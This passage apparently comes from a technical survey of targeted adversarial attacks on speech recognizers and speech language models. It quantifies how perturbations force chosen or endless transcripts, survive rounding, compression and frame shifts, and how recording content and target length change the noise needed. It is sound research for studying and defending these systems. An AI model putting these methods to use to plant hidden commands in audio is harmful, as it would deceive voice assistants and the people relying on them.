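With this change, the attack produced the exact target for 52.9% to 100% of the recordings, depending on the version of Whisper. The multilingual versions were generally harder to attack than the English-only ones. Model size had no consistent effect. Among the multilingual versions, the attack worked on 14 of 17 recordings for both the smallest and the largest, but on only nine for the "small" version. With so few recordings, differences of this size are weak evidence about which model is safer.

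Olivier and Raj say they counted an attack as successful only if its plain signal-to-noise ratio was above 30 dB. But they list average ratios of 29.5 dB and 26.6 dB for successful attacks on the two largest multilingual versions, which would be impossible under that rule. They may not have applied it to those versions, in which case the success rates for those two aren't strictly comparable with the others.

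These experiments don't measure how much text an attacker can force Whisper to output, because they all used the same 29-character target. In a recording of several seconds, that is well below the rate of normal speech.

Liu and colleagues used the same sentence to replace entire transcripts. With prefixes of two or three seconds, they obtained the exact target in 83.91% to 99.59% of attempts, depending on the version of Whisper. The prefix makes the decoder output the sentence and then the end-of-text token, so Whisper never transcribes the speech that follows. Liu and colleagues report no such results for CTC recognizers, which have no end-of-text token and process every frame. *Muting Whisper* (2024) used a 0.64-second prefix to force the end-of-text token immediately and leave the transcript empty.

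### Longer output without a chosen text

An attacker can also try to delay the end-of-text token so that the recognizer keeps producing tokens. This wastes computing time and can make the service unavailable to other users. *SlothSpeech* (Haque, Shah and colleagues, 2023) did this with small perturbations on Speech2Text, Speech2Text2 and Whisper, three recognizers with attention decoders.

The attack's loss lowers the score of the end-of-text token at every step. It is also meant to raise the score of the second most likely token at the last step, where the recognizer would normally stop, so that this token replaces the end-of-text token. (The printed formula adds this term to the loss, which the attack minimizes, so it would lower the score instead, but the intention is clear from the paper's text.) The attacker doesn't specify which text should follow.

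When Haque and colleagues attacked Speech2Text on LibriSpeech, its average output rose from 22 tokens to 1,001. That was the maximum they allowed, so every attacked recording reached the cap. Random noise of similar strength did not change the average. For a ten-second recording, 1,001 tokens would be about 100 per second, far more than a CTC recognizer with 20-millisecond frames could output.

The average processing time rose 40-fold, from 218 to 8,722 milliseconds, while the number of tokens rose 45-fold. This fits the explanation in *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, that the number of decoder runs grows in proportion to the length of the output.

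Speech2Text sometimes failed to stop even without an attack. On another dataset, OpenSLR, its transcript of at least one unaltered recording reached the cap of 1,001 tokens. The attack seems to have reliably triggered an existing weakness.

Whisper was much more resistant. Its average output on LibriSpeech rose from about 23 tokens to 43. The longest output on any dataset was 441 tokens, close to the 448 positions in Whisper's decoder. Long outputs were possible but rare in this experiment, which used only 100 optimization steps per recording.

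Haque and colleagues didn't attack CTC recognizers, because these compute a fixed number of symbols for a given recording, one per frame, and then merge repeats and remove blanks. A perturbation can leave more characters in the transcript, up to the frame limit, but it can't make the network compute more frames.

*TransferBreaker* (2026), which examines the errors that attacks cause in several recognizers, describes the same contrast. Under attack, Whisper can get stuck repeating itself or produce fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. *TransferBreaker* calls the insertions "unbounded", but Whisper's token limit bounds them, and the output in this example has fewer words than the original sentence.

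CTC recognizers can also insert many extra words despite the frame limit. MMS-1B, for example, reached a word error rate of 171.0% on Portuguese because it broke single words into several malformed fragments. The frame limit applies to symbols, and the same number of symbols can form a few long words or many short ones.

More recent work targets spoken replies instead of transcripts. Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Never Stop Speaking*, attacked three speech language models, which take speech as input and can answer it. They changed each sample by at most 0.0001, which is about three steps in a 16-bit file if full volume is 1. Between 83% and 87% of the attacked recordings led to replies that reached the 1,024-token cap. On one model, the average reply grew from 198 tokens to 942.

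Suppressing the end-of-text token was again decisive. When Cheng and colleagues removed the loss term that does this, the success rate in one test fell from 84% to 12%. But the longer replies contained little extra speech. Their wording stayed close to that of the normal replies, and most of the additional tokens produced silence.

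## Fitting the attack into a 16-bit file

Even when the target text fits into the available frames, saving the altered recording as a 16-bit file can undo part of the perturbation in two ways. The optimizer treats each sample as a real number and may change one by 0.37, but the file holds only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Saving therefore rounds every sample to the nearest whole number, which is called quantization, and cuts off values outside the range, which is called clipping.

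### Rounding

The original recording consists of whole numbers, so rounding x + δ has the same effect as rounding δ alone. A change of 0.37 becomes 0, and a change of 0.61 becomes 1. Rounding moves each sample by at most half a step.

Rounding matters more in quiet recordings. At −45 dB, the quiet end of the range that Carlini and Wagner reported, the perturbation can change a sample by up to 56 steps in either direction if the recording has a peak of 10,000. A rounding error of half a step is less than 1% of that maximum. If the recording has a peak of 200, the maximum is only about one step. After rounding, every sample of δ is −1, 0 or 1, and every change smaller than half a step disappears. Below −52 dB, the largest change in such a recording is less than half a step, so rounding erases the whole perturbation.

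The quietest perturbation a 16-bit file can hold changes a sample by one step. If the audio peaks at 10,000, that is −80 dB relative to the peak, far quieter than an attack has to be. If the audio peaks at 200, it is −46 dB, so no optimizer can get much below −45 dB.

### Clipping

Clipping limits the perturbation in loud recordings, because a sample at 32,767 can't be raised any further. If a recording peaks at that value, a perturbation at −31 dB may change samples by up to 923 steps, and any sample above 31,844 lacks room for the full upward change. A recording that peaks at 10,000 has more than 22,000 steps of room at its loudest point, so ordinary distortion levels don't cause clipping.

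Carlini and Wagner included the range limit in the optimization problem and enforced it by clipping. Where the limit restricts the change to some samples, the optimizer can compensate by changing others.

### Noise during the optimization

Rounding is harder to include. A sample's rounded value stays at 1 as the sample moves from 0.6 to 1.4, then jumps to 2 just past 1.5. The gradient of the rounded value is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives the optimizer no direction to follow. If the attacker ignores rounding until the end, the optimizer may overfit by settling on a perturbation that works only at its exact real values.

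The talk slides for *Audio Adversarial Examples* give the remedy, which is to add some Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) while computing the perturbation δ. If the noise is new at every step, δ has to work for many slightly different versions of the recording, and the rounded version is close to these.

The noise doesn't need to be loud to exceed the rounding errors. These errors are usually spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 steps, so their typical size is 0.29 steps (1/√12). Noise with a typical size of one step is more than three times as large.

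### The shrinking bound in the released code

The code released with *Audio Adversarial Examples* rounds and clips the samples when it saves the file. During the optimization, it caps the perturbation at 2,000 steps, and it multiplies this bound by 0.8 after each success. Each cut lowers the bound by 1.94 dB:

20 · log10(0.8) = −1.94

For a recording with a peak of 10,000, the initial bound is −14 dB, and −31 dB corresponds to 282 steps. Eight cuts lower the bound to 336 steps and nine lower it to 268, so it passes −31 dB at the ninth cut. Sixteen cuts lower it to 56 steps, or −45 dB. For a recording with a peak of 200, the initial bound is ten times the peak, and reaching −31 dB takes 27 cuts.

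The attack may need fewer cuts than this. If the perturbation's peak is already below the bound when the attack succeeds, the code lowers the bound to that peak before multiplying it by 0.8. According to a comment in the code, a factor closer to 1 gives a better result but takes longer.

Every ten steps, the code checks whether the transcript matches the target. In the ordinary mode, it checks the audio before rounding. If the target has never appeared by the last step, the code saves the current audio anyway. A saved file therefore doesn't prove that the attack worked, and according to the instructions, users should run a separate program to transcribe it.

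The released code for *Audio Adversarial Examples* is also not the code used in the paper, according to its instructions, which point to an older version for reproducing the results. By default, the released code runs 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 100, while the paper gives a maximum of 5,000 steps and a learning rate of 10. The paper doesn't specify how much the bound shrinks after each success, so the count of nine cuts may not apply to the 2018 experiments.

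### Surviving noise, MP3 and coarser rounding

Rounding to 16 bits is a mild disturbance compared with others that attackers have prepared for. Carlini and Wagner made sturdier examples that withstood random noise at −30 dB, but these had about 10 dB more distortion. In a recording with a peak of 10,000, that noise reaches 316 steps, which is over 600 times the largest rounding error.

Making the perturbation survive MP3 compression raised its distortion by about 15 dB, which makes its peak 5.6 times as high. Adding each increase to the mean of −31 dB would give about −21 dB for noise and −16 dB for MP3. Carlini and Wagner don't say how many recordings the two increases are based on.

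MP3 compression has no useful gradient either. The attack gets around this with the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient of the loss for the compressed recording and applies it to the uncompressed one, as if compression had changed nothing. Single steps are often wrong, but the errors average out over many steps.

Without such preparation, MP3 compression stops the attack. In *ADAGIO*, Das et al. (2018) applied Carlini and Wagner's attack to 100 Common Voice clips, with five targets each. The success rate on DeepSpeech was 92.45% without compression and 0% with either MP3 or AMR, a format designed for speech.

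MP3 is less useful as a general defence. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) tested it against attacks designed to cause errors of any kind. MP3 lowered Whisper's word error rate from 38.5% to 19.6%, but raised that of wav2vec 2.0 from 10.1% to 17.5%, doing more harm there than the attack itself.

Much weaker noise breaks ordinary examples. Liu, Wan and Ding (2019), in *Towards Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, ran Carlini and Wagner's public code on Common Voice clips and added random noise to the results. Most examples stopped producing the target text once the noise exceeded ±10 steps, and all of them did at ±25. Noise of ±10 steps has a typical size of 5.8 steps, 20 times that of rounding errors, so examples that fail only at this level easily withstand rounding to 16 bits.

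Rounding can also serve as a defence if it is coarse enough. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, rounded each sample to the nearest multiple of 256, leaving as many levels as an 8-bit file has. They then attacked DeepSpeech with perturbations in multiples of 256 to account for the rounding. These attacks succeeded for 98% of LibriSpeech recordings and 100% of Common Voice recordings.

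The mean relative peak distortion rose from −36.06 to −11.02 dB on LibriSpeech and from −35.65 to −9.48 dB on Common Voice, so the peak became about 18 to 20 times as high. Yang and colleagues describe the increase as small enough for human ears to ignore, but both of the higher levels are louder than the −45 to −15 dB range they cite as tolerable.

| Disturbance | Largest change to a sample | Effect on the attack |
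|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 bits | 0.5 steps | no separate measurement |
| Random noise of ±10 | 10 steps | most ordinary examples fail above this level |
| Random noise of ±25 | 25 steps | all ordinary examples fail |
| Rounding to multiples of 256 | 128 steps | survival cost 25 to 26 dB |
| Random noise at −30 dB, for a peak of 10,000 | 316 steps | survival cost about 10 dB |

Coarse rounding required more distortion than the stronger noise at the bottom of the table, probably because of how Yang and colleagues built their attack. Their perturbation could change a sample only by a multiple of 256 steps. A smaller change can be enough if the sample is already close to the point where it would round to the next multiple, so a more flexible attack might need less distortion.

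*aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) used such a method for a different purpose, perturbing audio puzzles so that people can solve them but speech recognizers can't. Rounding to multiples of 1,024 helped the recognizers, and one of them, Jasper, solved more than 16% of the puzzles. When the optimization included the rounding, with an approximate gradient in place of the missing one, Jasper solved 6%.

### Where the frames begin

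An attack can also overfit to the positions of the frames. DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples, and normally divides the recording at the same points throughout the optimization. To test the effect of moving these points, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, added up to 800 samples (0.05 seconds) of silence to the start of four examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method.

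The silence does not alter the example's samples, but it changes which of them share a frame. The edit distance between transcript and target rose from 0 to as much as 30 characters, for targets of 22 to 51 characters. Shifts of 320 and 640 samples did not increase the distance, because the frames then divide the recording at the same points as before.

Published examples for Lingvo, a Google recognizer, showed the same pattern, except that it repeated every 512 samples, the distance between Lingvo's frames. Examples made mainly to withstand room echoes were less sensitive to the shift, probably because echoes also contain delayed copies of the sound.

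The remedy resembles the one for rounding. At every step, Dörr and colleagues added 320 samples of silence and divided them at random between the beginning and the end of the recording. They then discarded the gradient for the silent samples and updated δ as usual. The expected number of different offsets after N steps is

320 · (1 − (319/320)^N)

which gives 306 of the 320 possible offsets after 1,000 steps. Three of the four new examples then produced the exact target at every offset tested, and the fourth was wrong by at most one character.

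It is unclear how much distortion this adds, because Dörr and colleagues set a fixed cap instead of searching for the quietest perturbation that worked. In a further test with a music clip, they capped the perturbation at 70 dB in absolute terms, or about 3,160 steps, well above the initial bound in Carlini and Wagner's code.

This overfitting does no harm if the attacker supplies a complete file and the recognizer always starts at the first sample, because the frames then stay in place. It matters when a program trims silence or splits a continuous stream, or when a microphone records the sound. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) therefore includes random time shifts among its simulated disturbances.

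### How many attacks fail after rounding

No published study appears to have measured how many finished attacks fail because of 16-bit rounding alone. The available figures are for much coarser rounding or a different kind of rounding.

Yang and colleagues also tested 25 songs in which other researchers had hidden commands to attack Kaldi. All 25 worked as supplied, but only one (4%) still worked after rounding to multiples of 256.

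*PhantomSound* (2023), by contrast, attacked commercial services without access to their models and found that coarse rounding had no effect on the attacks on Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Only the attack on IBM was affected, with success rates of 73%, 61% and 47% after rounding to multiples of 256, 512 and 1,024. An attacker without gradients usually needs a stronger perturbation, which may be why rounding did not stop these attacks.

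The closest recent measurement concerns the recognizer's arithmetic. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) left the audio unchanged and ran the same model in three number formats. FP16 and BF16 round more coarsely than FP32. Near 10,000, neighbouring numbers are about 0.001 apart in FP32, 8 apart in FP16 and 64 apart in BF16.

Attacks on 100 LibriSpeech recordings all produced the exact target on a CTC recognizer built on wav2vec 2.0 when it ran in FP32, the format used for the attack. In FP16, 28% failed, and in BF16, 83% did. Many of the failures were near misses, since the average word error rate in BF16 was only 26%. The change of format barely affected normal recordings, whose word error rate was 2.04% in FP32 and 2.05% in BF16.

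Coarser arithmetic didn't always cause more failures. On Whisper, 72% of the attacks computed in FP32 failed in FP16, but only 61% failed in BF16, which is less precise. These percentages don't measure the effect of rounding the file, because the errors arise throughout the network and not in the audio samples.

As with the other disturbances, attackers can prepare for a change of format. Pizarro and colleagues optimized perturbations for all three formats at once, and every attack succeeded again. On German recordings, the segmental signal-to-noise ratio for the CTC recognizers was 17.4 to 18.8 dB, compared with 19.0 to 20.0 dB for attacks on a single format. The ratio therefore fell by only about 1 to 2.4 dB, although the attacks on all three formats ran for 1,000 steps and the others for 4,000.

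## How the content of the original recording changes the cost

Most of the experiments described so far started from speech, but the attack also works on recordings that contain no speech. For *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner took five-second clips of classical music and made DeepSpeech transcribe them as sentences from Common Voice. The mean relative peak distortion was −20 dB, compared with −31 dB for speech. They also ran the optimization for 20,000 steps, four times the maximum they allowed for speech.

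The paper describes the distortion as "slightly larger", but a difference of 11 dB makes the perturbation's peak 3.5 times as high. If the attack on music used the second-pass loss, the right comparison is with −38 dB, and the peak was eight times as high. The paper doesn't specify which loss the attack used, the number of clips or how much the distortion varied between them.

Some of the gap may come from the volume of the clips. A perturbation that peaks at 282 is at −31 dB relative to a speech recording that peaks at 10,000, but at −20.5 dB relative to a quiet piece of music that peaks at 3,000. Without the clips' peak levels, we can't tell how much larger the perturbations were in absolute terms. Volume doesn't explain the extra optimization steps, though, and with only 5,000 steps the distortion on music would probably have been even higher.

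Speech in the original recording may contain sounds that the attacker can reuse for the target phrase, but it also contains words that the attacker has to suppress. Instrumental music has neither, and it is harder to attack, which suggests that, on DeepSpeech, the reusable sounds matter more than the words to be suppressed.

### A cello suite and a pop song

Hiromu Yakura and Jun Sakuma compared music with and without singing in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*. They used four seconds of Bach's Cello Suite No. 1, from Carlini and Wagner's published samples, and four seconds of "To the Sky" by Owl City, which has vocals. They attacked DeepSpeech with three targets, playing each example ten times through a loudspeaker and ten times over the radio. The table gives the highest plain signal-to-noise ratio at which every playback produced the target, so a higher figure means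 less noise was enough.

| Target | Bach | Owl City | Advantage of the song |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 11.8 dB | 2.5 dB |
| "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 13.4 dB | 8.1 dB |
| "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 2.6 dB | 2.4 dB |

The song needed less noise for all three targets. It also did so when only half of the playbacks had to succeed, with advantages of 0.3, 8.0 and 4.5 dB. (The paper's text says that the Bach examples had the higher ratios, but its tables show the opposite.)

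Yakura and Sakuma attribute the difference to speech sounds in the singing, which combine with the perturbation to form the target. They credit this idea to *CommanderSong* (2018), an attack on Kaldi that hid commands in 26 pop, rock, rap and soft songs.

Two clips are not much evidence, and they may also differ in power. A pop song usually has more power than a solo cello at the same peak level, so the same perturbation would give the song a higher signal-to-noise ratio. But the difference in power would add the same number of decibels for every target, and the song's advantage varied from 2.4 to 8.1 dB. Something specific to each target must also have contributed, whether the sounds in the song or luck in the optimization.

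### Fitting the target's timing to the recording

With CTC, the optimizer can place each letter wherever the recording makes it easiest. The attack on Kaldi by Schönherr and colleagues instead has to assign each frame a state, which is a speech sound or part of one, before optimization starts.

The simplest choice is to divide the recording equally among the target's states. Schönherr and colleagues instead used forced alignment, a standard procedure in Kaldi that finds when each sound of a known transcript occurs in a recording. They gave it the target in place of the correct transcript, so it searches for the timing at which the recording comes closest to the target.

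Suppose the target consists of an "s" followed by an "o", and the recording has six frames. In the original recording, the network gives "s" a probability of 0.2 in the first frame and 0.01 in the others, and it gives "o" a probability of 0.1 in each of the last five. Equal division assigns three frames to each sound, and the probability of that timing is

0.2 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00000002

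Forced alignment would assign only the first frame to "s" and the rest to "o":

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002

This timing is 100 times as probable. (Kaldi's calculation also considers how common each state is and how long it usually lasts.)

The attack's loss is the cross-entropy between the target states and the network's output. With one state assigned to each frame, it is

loss = −Σ log(probability of the assigned state in frame t)

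The loss in the example is therefore 17.7 with equal division and 13.1 with forced alignment before any samples are changed, so forced alignment gives the optimizer a better starting point.

Schönherr and colleagues tested the effect on 70 recordings of ten people reading from the Wall Street Journal, running 500 optimization steps on each. When they used hearing thresholds, they let the perturbation exceed those thresholds by up to 20 dB.

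| Hearing thresholds | Timing | Word error rate | Audible noise φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| not used | equal division | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| 20 dB allowance | equal division | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| 20 dB allowance | forced alignment | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

An attacker usually has to add more noise to get fewer errors, as the first two rows show. Forced alignment reduced both the noise and the errors because the recording had to change less. More frames could then reach their assigned states within 500 steps, which lowered the word error rate. The noise fell because each step changes the samples in proportion to the gradient, and frames that already nearly match their assigned states contribute little to the gradient.

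The hearing thresholds probably add to the benefit. An "s" needs energy at high frequencies. Equal division may put it in a pause, where even faint noise is audible, while forced alignment tends to put it where the recording has a hiss. The hiss raises the hearing threshold at the same frequencies, so the perturbation can be larger before it becomes audible. This would be a side effect, since the thresholds aren't used to set the timing.

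Forced alignment didn't help when the allowance was 0 dB. The word error rate was very high with either timing, presumably because the attack had too little room to change the sounds. For some pairs of recording and target, Kaldi can't find an alignment, and the attack uses equal division instead. Schönherr and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

### Why music did better against Kaldi

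Schönherr and colleagues also attacked 70 music clips and 72 speech clips, using the same target for all. Under tight hearing thresholds, the music clips had lower word error rates and less audible noise than the speech clips, which seems to contradict Carlini and Wagner's result.

| Allowance | Steps | Word error rate, speech | Word error rate, music | φ, speech | φ, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
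| 10 dB | 500 | 92.69% | 60.07% | 4.70 dB | 2.98 dB |
| 10 dB | 1,000 | 76.96% | 56.42% | 5.72 dB | 3.20 dB |
| 0 dB | 500 | 138.21% | 77.08% | 3.05 dB | 2.02 dB |
| 0 dB | 1,000 | 128.93% | 77.60% | 3.61 dB | 2.30 dB |

The word error rate exaggerates the advantage of music over speech. When an attack on speech fails, Kaldi may transcribe the original words, and every extra word counts as an error. A failed attack on instrumental music may leave an empty transcript, which has a word error rate of 100%. If half of the attacks succeed on each type of recording, and the failures average 185% on speech and 100% on music, the overall word error rates are 92.5% and 50%.

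In another experiment, Schönherr and colleagues counted only exact matches as successes. They tested 100 random pairs of recordings and targets for speech and 100 for music, with up to 5,000 steps per attack. The number of failures ranged from two for speech with a 40 dB allowance to nine for music with no allowance. With no allowance, speech therefore failed no more often than music.

Even when the attack didn't use hearing thresholds, φ, which leaves out masked noise, was 4.92 dB for music and 10.11 dB for speech after 500 steps. Music often sounds continuously and covers a wide range of frequencies, so it can mask noise that would be audible in the pauses between words. The same perturbation can therefore have a much lower φ on music, so the lower value doesn't show that music needs a smaller perturbation.

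Carlini and Wagner didn't use hearing thresholds to limit the noise, so any extra difficulty increased the distortion, whereas in the Kaldi experiment, which did, it led to wrong words. Music also let the attack add more noise because its thresholds are higher.

The recognizers also differ in how they handle errors. An attack on DeepSpeech fails if one letter is wrong, but Kaldi can output only words from its dictionary, so its search may find the target word even if some of the speech sounds are unclear. Nobody appears to have tested the same music and speech on both recognizers with the same limits, so it is unclear how much of the difference this explains.

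The content of a recording can also affect which frequencies the perturbation uses. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026), a study of attacks on language models that accept audio, found 1.4 times as much perturbation energy below 400 Hz in music as in speech.

Schönherr and colleagues recommend that attackers who can choose the recording use music, birdsong or other sounds without speech, because the attack has to obscure any original speech. Their listening test covered three clips each of speech, music and birdsong. Listeners often rated the versions made with hearing thresholds about as highly as the original for only one of the nine clips, a birdsong clip.

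### Birdsong and music in 2021

Three years later, Eisenhofer and colleagues used the same attack on an unmodified Kaldi, with and without hearing thresholds. They ran each attack for up to 2,000 steps, tried four learning rates, and kept the successful result with the least noise.

| Recording | Successes without thresholds | Mean segmental ratio | Successes with thresholds | Mean segmental ratio |
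|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB |
| Birdsong | 50 of 50 | 11.83 dB | 5 of 50 | 17.76 dB |
| Music | 45 of 50 | 23.26 dB | 3 of 50 | 28.06 dB |

Eisenhofer and colleagues warn that music inflates the segmental ratio. Music had by far the best ratio, but the altered music clips sounded about as distorted as those made from other kinds of recording.

Their explanation, that music has wider swings in energy, is less convincing. If the amount of noise was as similar as they report, the segmental ratio depends only on the recording's average decibel level across segments, so the music must have averaged about 11 dB higher than the birdsong. Wide swings alone wouldn't cause this, because quiet segments pull the average down. The music was probably louder or had fewer near-silent gaps.

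Without hearing thresholds, the attack failed on five of the 50 music clips. But it succeeded on all 50 when Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked a version of Kaldi that they had trained to ignore inaudible sounds, with their filter at its mildest setting. The successful attacks also added less noise, with a mean segmental ratio of 26.35 dB. The five failures therefore don't show that music is unsuitable for the attack.

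With hearing thresholds, the attack succeeded on only 3 music clips and 5 birdsong clips, compared with 37 speech clips. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 experiment, in which at least 91 of 100 music attacks succeeded at every allowance tested. One difference is that the 2018 attacks ran for up to 5,000 steps.

The 2021 comparison also favoured speech, because Eisenhofer and colleagues deliberately chose speech clips and a target that were easy for the attacker. They don't mention choosing the music or birdsong this way. The ratios of 17.76 and 28.06 dB come from so few successes that they probably reflect unusually easy clips.

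### How far the target is from the original words

If an attack can reuse sounds in the original recording, a target that sounds similar to the recording should need less noise. This is an inference, because no published study appears to have measured it directly. Forced alignment, the singing in the Owl City clip, and the near misses with similar-sounding targets in *Houdini* all support it. But an attack can succeed without this similarity, since Carlini and Wagner's randomly chosen targets all worked.

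A direct test would use one recording and several targets of equal length, each at a different distance from the original words. The distance could be an edit distance between letters or between speech sounds, which can give very different results. "Night" and "knight" differ by one letter, as do "though" and "tough", but the first pair sounds identical and the second has no speech sounds in common. DeepSpeech is trained on sounds but outputs letters, so both distances might matter. Timing might matter too, because a matching sound is less useful if it occurs at the other end of the sentence.

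Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, came closest to such a test. They attacked English and German versions of DeepSpeech, creating 40 attacks for each of four kinds of target: an unrelated sentence of about the same length, a longer one, a shorter one, and the original sentence with a negation inserted.

The unrelated sentences and the negations differ greatly in their distance from the original, so comparing their distortion would help show how the original's content changes the cost. Markert and colleagues recorded the distortion but report only whether it differed significantly between the two languages. The success rates don't help, because both kinds of target succeeded every time.

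They also tried to replace single speech sounds, for example changing "can" to "con" or the German "Frau" (woman) to "frei" (free). They had only seven examples for each type of sound in each language, which they considered too few for statistical tests. They give no distortion figures.

One English and one German attack failed completely, both with longer targets. In the English attack, the original recording was "Poor Alice" and the target was "Alexa open the door and shut down alarm". Markert and colleagues write that an attack is likely to fail if the target has many letters and sounds that are missing from the original.

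Length could explain the English failure as well as missing sounds could. The target has 39 characters and one doubled letter, so DeepSpeech needs 40 frames, or 0.8 seconds, to output it. At 150 words per minute, the recording's two words would also take 0.8 seconds, so the target used every available frame unless the recording included some silence or the speaker was slow. The German target had 69 characters and the original text had 24, so the effects of length and missing sounds are hard to separate there too.

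Attacks on the German system generally needed less noise than attacks on the English one. The difference was statistically significant for three of the four kinds of target, but not for the inserted negation. The German recognizer was trained on about 160 hours of speech and the English one on 1,000, so this result doesn't show that German recordings are easier to alter.

*Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) compared how easily different target texts can be forced. But it used universal perturbations, which have to work on many recordings and so can't be fitted to the words in any one.

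### Which sounds shift under attack

In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined how attacks on DeepSpeech affect different speech sounds. They used recordings of 109 English speakers, with 16 target transcriptions ranging from "yes" to long sentences containing every letter of the alphabet.

They report that vowels tended to become more central, closer to the neutral vowel at the start of "about". Fricatives (such as "s" and "sh") and affricates (such as "ch" and "j") were especially unstable. The contrast between voiced and unvoiced stops, such as "b" and "p", became less clear. Phrases rich in vowels, such as "open the door", were more stable.

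Dar and colleagues don't report how many individual sounds changed. They also group their results by the sounds in the target, not by how those sounds differ from the ones in the original recording.

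## How distortion grows with the length of the target

The amount of noise an attack needs depends on the length of the target as well as the content of the recording. Carlini and Wagner estimated in 2018 that each extra character in the target raised the relative peak distortion by about 0.1 dB on DeepSpeech. They also found that a longer recording made a given target easier to reach, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out, although they couldn't confirm this statistically.

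### A tenth of a decibel per character

Because decibels are logarithmic, an increase of 0.1 dB per character multiplies the perturbation's peak by the same factor each time. One extra character raises the peak by 1.2%, ten raise it by 12%, and 60 double it. If a 40-character target needs a peak of 282 steps, an 80-character target in the same recording would need about 447.

The effect of length is small compared with the differences between individual examples. Their distortion ranged from −45 to −15 dB, and length alone would explain that range only if some targets were 300 characters longer than others. Two ordinary sentences might differ by 50 characters, which accounts for 5 dB. Most of the spread must come from other things, such as the loudness and content of the recording.

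Carlini and Wagner don't explain how they arrived at 0.1 dB or give a margin of error. Their data suited the question of target length because each clip had ten targets, which allows comparisons on the same recording. For recording length they had only 100 clips, which also differed in speaker, words and volume. This may be why they couldn't confirm that the effects cancel.

If the effects do cancel, each extra second of recording would have to reduce the distortion by about 1.5 dB. At the ordinary pace of about 15 characters per second, a target that grows in step with the recording gains 15 characters for every extra second, which adds 1.5 dB.

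The distortion at the maximum rate of 50 characters per second allows a rough check of the slope of 0.1 dB per character. If the clips lasted five seconds, a target at that rate would have 250 characters, 200 more than an ordinary target of 50. The extra characters should then add 20 dB, which matches the difference between the mean of −38 dB for ordinary targets and −18 dB at the maximum rate.

The exact match is partly luck. Carlini and Wagner reported the slope for attacks with the CTC loss, but both means come from attacks with the second-pass loss. The prediction also depends on the assumed clip length, and would be 10 dB for three seconds and 30 dB for seven. A target at the full rate has only one possible alignment, which probably makes it harder to force than its length alone would. The slope still gives a plausible figure for targets much longer than ordinary sentences, but this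 check can't confirm the value of 0.1 dB.

### Why a longer recording helps

Carlini and Wagner offer a partial explanation for the effect of recording length. A long recording contains many sounds, and the attacker can silence the ones that don't fit until the rest nearly match the target. In a short recording, the attacker has to create new sounds.

If the target is "open the door" and the recording is "please open the window before the doctor arrives", the attacker can keep "open the" and the beginning of "doctor", and silence most of the rest. This works because silencing speech takes less distortion than forcing new text. If the recording is "yes", the attacker has to create almost the whole target.

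The extra frames also give the optimizer more freedom in timing. A 25-character target without doubled letters has about 5 × 10^19 alignments in a one-second recording and about 2.5 × 10^35 in a two-second one. Some of the alignments in the longer recording will fit it better than any alignment fits the shorter one.

Both explanations suggest that distortion depends less on the number of characters than on how many there are per second of audio. Researchers who attacked Kaldi tested this more directly.

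### Phones per second on Kaldi

Schönherr and colleagues varied the phone rate, the number of speech sounds in the target per second of the original recording, by combining speech recordings of different lengths with different targets. They ran 200 attacks for each point on their curve. Each attack ran for 500 steps, and its distortion could exceed the hearing thresholds by up to 20 dB.

The word error rate was lowest at about 4 phones per second and rose clearly at higher rates. Lower rates made no significant difference, so an attacker gains little from spreading the target text over more audio. The researchers chose 4 over a lower rate partly because longer recordings take longer to process.

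Ordinary speech has roughly ten phones per second, so four phones per second is less than half the normal pace. In one example, the recognizer transcribes a 21-word sentence about a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you". At four phones per second, this 24-phone target would need a six-second recording. The original sentence takes about eight seconds to read aloud at 150 words per minute, so the target fits with about two seconds to spare.

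In the experiment where at least 91 of 100 attacks produced the exact target, Schönherr and colleagues used only pairs of recordings and targets with at most 6 target phones per second of audio. If a random pair exceeded that rate, they picked another recording. The high success rates therefore apply to targets that, spoken at a normal pace, would last at most about 60% as long as the recording.

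The word error rate may understate the advantage of short targets. If Kaldi adds one stray word, the rate is 25% for a four-word target but 5% for a 20-word target. Low phone rates had the best results even though each mistake raises their error rate more.

Kaldi also has a maximum phone rate, but it restricts attacks less than DeepSpeech's limit on characters. In the standard setup, each phone passes through three states, and each state takes at least one 10-millisecond frame. A phone therefore takes at least 30 milliseconds, so the maximum is about 33 phones per second, though errors begin to increase at much lower rates.

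### Why the noise levels off

Three years later, Eisenhofer and colleagues measured noise as well as errors. They took target texts of different lengths from the Wall Street Journal collection and ran 20 attacks of at most 1,000 steps at each rate from 1 to 20 phones per second, for 400 attacks in total. The attacks added more noise as the phone rate rose, so the segmental signal-to-noise ratio fell, but it levelled off beyond 12 phones per second.

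They conclude that their usual rate of about 4.8 phones per second is adequate. That is the rate for fitting the 24 phones of "send secret financial report" into a five-second recording. The phrase has 28 characters, or about 1.17 per phone, so 12 phones per second is about 14 characters per second, and 20 is about 23. Even the higher rate is less than half of what DeepSpeech can output.

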